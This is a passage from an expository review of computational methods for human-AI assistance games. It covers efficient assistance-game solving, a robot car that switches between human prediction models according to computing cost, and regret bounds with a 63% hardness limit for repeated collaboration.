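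A person who reasons about the assistant creates a different difficulty. Their next action depends on what the assistant plans to do later, and the assistant's plan depends on how it will interpret that action. The original solution to the assistance game handled this by searching over tables that list one human action for every goal. Malik and colleagues noticed that the tables are unnecessary. While it is evaluating a plan, the assistant already knows how that plan responds to each human action, and the person knows the goal. The assistant can therefore calculate each action's value to the person directly:

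$$Q_H(s, a^H; \theta) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)\, V_{v(a^H)}(s'; \theta),$$

where $v(a^H)$ is what the assistant plans to do after seeing $a^H$, and $V$ is the value of that continuation. With ten human actions and twenty goals, this takes 200 values for each plan and state of the task, and replaces $10^{20}$ tables. The person doesn't have to be perfectly rational either. The method works if they choose by the Boltzmann formula, as long as their values take the assistant's plan into account.

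Malik and colleagues timed both methods on a cooking game with two ingredients.

| Possible recipes | Original method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | Ran out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 6 | Ran out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

Adding ingredients was harder for both methods because each ingredient adds an action for both players. With three ingredients, the original method hadn't finished after two hours, while the new one took five seconds. The new method avoids the computation the tables required, but the assistant still has to compare its own branching plans.

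With this computation, the pair cooked the right meal every time in another set of simulations, while a person who ignored the robot and a robot that only watched failed up to half the time. Most of that benefit required the person to cooperate. Malik and colleagues varied the simulated person's behavior and found success rates above 90% if the person taught the robot, about 70% if they were rational but ignored it, and about 40% if they ignored it and made random mistakes. Lazarski and Fisac avoid most of the computation by planning for one uncertain step and stopping after one round of nested reasoning, which is exact for some tasks.

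### Paying for a better model only when it matters

A driver on an empty road hardly needs to think about other drivers, but one squeezing into a tight gap does. Sripathy, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamically Switching Human Prediction Models for Efficient Planning*, built a robot car that changes its human model according to the situation. It has a ladder of three models:

- *Constant speed.* The other driver keeps their present speed and direction.
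- *The person plans first.* The driver chooses the best course for themselves, on the assumption that the robot will keep its present speed. The robot then plans around that course.
- *The person responds.* The driver chooses the best response to whatever the robot does. For every plan it considers, the robot has to work out the driver's answer, so one optimisation is nested inside another.

Planning takes about twice as long with the second model as with the first, and about four times as long with the third. The second and third models need an estimate of what drivers care about, which Sripathy and colleagues obtained by applying inverse reinforcement learning to recordings of a person driving among automated cars.

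At each step, the robot plans five steps ahead with its current model, carries out the first action and plans again. To decide which model to use, it considers a "meta-reward" that subtracts the price of computation from the reward for driving well:

$$r_{\text{meta}} = r(x, u_R, u_H) - \lambda\, C(M).$$

Here $x$ contains the positions and speeds of the cars, $u_R$ and $u_H$ are the robot's and the person's actions, and $C(M)$ is the time needed to plan with model $M$. The designer sets $\lambda$, the penalty per unit of computing time. A low $\lambda$ makes the robot conservative, so it switches to the better model early, while a high $\lambda$ makes it save computing time.

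Finding the best sequence of models is impractical because three models and 20 steps give about 3.5 billion sequences, and comparing them would require knowing the person's future actions. Sripathy and colleagues therefore consider only the next step. Even then, planning with every model to pick the best would take longer than always using the slowest one. So the robot needs to estimate how much it would gain from a better model without planning with that model.

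### Estimating the gain

The robot starts from the plan it already has and asks how a better model would change it. It does this in four steps:

1. It takes the person's latest observed action as what the best model would have predicted. This saves running that model's full prediction.
2. It estimates how much the person would react to a small change $\Delta u_R$ in the robot's action, and predicts $\hat u_H = u_H + \dfrac{d u_H}{d u_R}\,\Delta u_R$.
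3. It approximates the reward near the current plan by a quadratic function and finds the $\Delta u_R$ that makes it largest.
4. It switches from the current model $M_1$ to the better model $M_2$ if the estimated gain in reward exceeds the price of the extra time:

$$\hat r(M_2) - r(M_1) > \lambda\left[C(M_2) - C(M_1)\right].$$

To illustrate the decision with invented numbers, suppose the robot is trying to move into the next lane. Let $u$ be how far it edges over in one step and $h$ how much room the other driver makes. The reward is $4u - 4(u-h)^2$, where the first term rewards progress and the second penalizes crowding the other car. Under the constant-speed model, $h$ is always 0, so the best choice is $u = 0.5$, for a reward of 1. The robot edges over by that amount, and the driver hasn't yet made any room.

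Now suppose that under the best model the driver makes 0.5 units of room for each extra unit the robot moves. If the robot changes its action by $\Delta$, the reward is

$$4(0.5+\Delta) - 4(0.5 + 0.5\Delta)^2 = 1 + 2\Delta - \Delta^2,$$

which is largest at $\Delta = 1$, where it equals 2. The estimated gain is 1. The best model takes four units of time and the constant-speed model takes one, so the extra computation costs $3\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the price is 0.3 and the robot switches. With $\lambda = 0.5$ the price is 1.5 and it doesn't.

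If the driver wouldn't react at all, the best change would be $\Delta = 0$ and the gain would be zero, so the robot would keep the model that needs less computation, however small the difference. A better model is worth the extra computation only if it improves the robot's action, either by predicting something different or by showing that the robot can influence the person.

At every step, the algorithm considers switching up to the best model. It skips the models in between because in an emergency there may be no time to move up one at a time. When it considers switching to a model that needs less computing, it looks at the next one down and runs that model's actual predictions. If it decides against switching down, it waits three steps before checking again.

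### Three situations on the road

Sripathy and colleagues tested the method in a driving simulator, with 30 starting positions for each of three situations. They compared robots that always used one model against two robots that switched between models, one conservative and one economical. The other driver was also simulated.

In the first situation, the two cars drive side by side towards a row of cones that leaves room for only one. The team used only the first two models here. The constant-speed robot often misjudged which car would go first, while the robot with the second model got through safely. Both switching robots earned nearly as much reward as the robot with the second model, and their computing times were closer to the constant-speed robot's. The conservative one used the second model before and during the bottleneck, and the economical one used it only when a collision was imminent.

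The second situation resembles Swamy and colleagues' merging test. The robot is trying to enter the left lane but the gap is too small, and only the third model predicts that the other driver will yield if the robot starts to edge over. The switching robots used this model for the merge and then went back to one that needed less computation. They earned rewards closer to those of the robot that always used the third model, and did so with much less computation. The economical robot saved some computing time by switching later, but it lost reward because it still had to switch eventually.

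In the third situation, the other driver wants to enter the robot's lane but has no room, and the robot can help by moving forwards or backwards. This situation is the closest of the three to an assistant's task and was the hardest for the method. Only the third model represents the robot's ability to help, although the second sometimes succeeded by accident when the robot backed off to avoid a crash. Both switching robots did better than the models that need less computation, but the economical one fell well behind the conservative one. The reward for making room comes several steps later, so an estimate that looks one step ahead undervalues the better model.

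### Limits of the method

Sripathy and colleagues had to set the penalty on computing time, $\lambda$, separately for each situation because, they explain, the rewards were on different scales. The conservative robot's $\lambda$ was 0.4 in the first situation, 0.1 in the second and 0.01 in the third, and the economical robot's ranged from 5.0 to 0.03. A designer who doesn't know what situations to expect would probably have to set $\lambda$ very low and give up some of the savings in computing time. The method is also unsuited to tasks where reward comes only at the end, because a single step then doesn't show whether a better model would help. The researchers suggest replacing the immediate reward with a learned estimate of long-term value.

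The ladder assumes that a model that needs more computation always produces better plans on average. That held in the simulator but often fails elsewhere. In Milli and Dragan's study, the pragmatic robot needed more elaborate reasoning than the literal one and did no better with real teachers. The method can't detect such failures because it uses the top model to estimate how the person will react. If that model overestimates people's willingness to yield, the method will also overestimate the benefit of using it, and the robot will use more computation and drive worse.

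The robot also has its own reward and doesn't have to infer the other driver's goal. If an assistant switched models, its belief about the goal would come from actions it had interpreted with the model that takes less compute. If the better model gives those actions different probabilities, the assistant should recompute its belief from the start. The method doesn't account for the time this takes.

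It is hard to compare how much computation these methods need because studies measure different parts of it. Sripathy and colleagues' totals include planning and deciding which model to use, but not learning what drivers care about. Fern and colleagues report time per decision, which leaves out the planning done in advance. Malik and colleagues gave each method 30,000 simulations in their larger cooking games. With four recipes and four ingredients, their method earned 0.63 on average and the standard one 0.43, but the two may not have used the same computing time, so a fair comparison would also need the time each simulation took. Without knowing the total computation each model needs, a designer can't tell how many decisions it takes before a large training run saves more computation than it used.

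### Guarantees for a pair that keeps learning

The work described so far measures computing cost on particular tasks. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues ask what any efficient algorithm could achieve when a person and an assistant work together repeatedly. In each of $T$ rounds, the person has a preference $\theta_t$ that the assistant can't see. The person acts, the assistant sees the action and responds, and both receive the same reward between 0 and 1. The preferences can change from round to round, but they can't depend on what happened earlier.

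The paper measures success by *assistance regret*, which compares the pair's total reward with what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned:

$$\alpha \max_{\pi_H, \pi_R} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H, \pi_R; \theta_t) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t.$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward in round $t$, and $\alpha$ is the share of the best possible total reward that the pair is expected to match. The maximum is taken over both the human's policy and the assistant's, so the pair has to learn a shared convention as well as good actions.

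Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give polynomial-time algorithms for both players. With $\alpha = 1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, the regret grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$, so regret per round shrinks towards zero and in the long run the pair earns at least 63% of what the best pair of policies would have earned. If the two agree beforehand on a code that uses sequences of human actions to represent assistant policies, the regret grows only as $\sqrt{T}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, which is the best rate any algorithm can achieve.

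The number of possible policy pairs is enormous. With ten actions each and twenty preferences, there are $10^{30}$. The algorithms avoid searching through them by treating the assistant's policy as a list of pairs, each made up of a human action and the response to it. Once the list is fixed, the person simply picks the pair that suits them best, so the value of a list $S$ is

$$V_\theta(S) = \max_{(a^H, a^R) \in S} r(a^H, a^R; \theta).$$

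Adding a pair to a long list helps no more than adding it to a shorter list that the long one contains. Functions with such diminishing returns are called submodular, and some fast methods reach at least 63% of their maximum.

The two players then need different algorithms. The person's algorithm works out a good joint plan, follows the person's half and rarely changes the plan. The assistant's algorithm learns separately how to respond to each human action and adapts quickly when the plan changes. The paper proves that the pair's regret is small if the joint plan is good, the person rarely changes it and the assistant adapts quickly to any changes.

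### Why 63% is the limit

No efficient algorithm can guarantee a share above 63% with regret that grows at a comparable rate, unless RP = NP. If RP equalled NP, randomised algorithms could quickly solve a large class of problems that most computer scientists believe to be hard.

The proof uses a game in which the person's actions are only signals. Suppose the person has two buttons and one of six equally likely preferences. The assistant can give response A, which satisfies preferences 1, 2, 4 and 5; response B, which satisfies 1, 2 and 3; or response C, which satisfies 4, 5 and 6. Assigning B and C to the buttons satisfies all six preferences. Starting with A because it satisfies the most leads to a total of only five, since either other response adds just one. With three responses, every combination is easy to check, but with hundreds of buttons and responses, even guaranteeing a combination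 that satisfies more than about 63% as many preferences as the best one is NP-hard.

This limit applies to the worst case, and many real tasks are easier. But the guarantee is of little use to a pair that works together for a realistic length of time. The bound also grows with the number of actions. If each partner has ten actions and the bound's unspecified constant is taken to be 1, it rules out total failure only after about $10^{15}$ rounds, or about $10^{10}$ with the agreed code. The researchers acknowledge that the bound may grow faster with the number of actions than it needs to, and in practice a pair could learn much faster.

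A more basic obstacle is that the person has to follow an algorithm too. The assistant's algorithm is fairly ordinary and uses only the assistant's own actions and the reward it receives. The person must solve an optimisation problem and stick to the resulting plan, which real users won't do. Many assistants also don't see the reward after each response.

If preferences can depend on earlier rounds, even these guarantees no longer hold. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues describe games in which an adversary picks each preference after seeing the history. With two human actions and three preferences, any pair of learners scores at least a sixth of a point less per round than the best fixed pair, however long they play. What someone wants next often depends on the help they have just received, though people aren't adversaries. The results also treat each round as a separate task. The paper leaves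 open how to extend them to a long task with one hidden goal, such as building a house in Minecraft.
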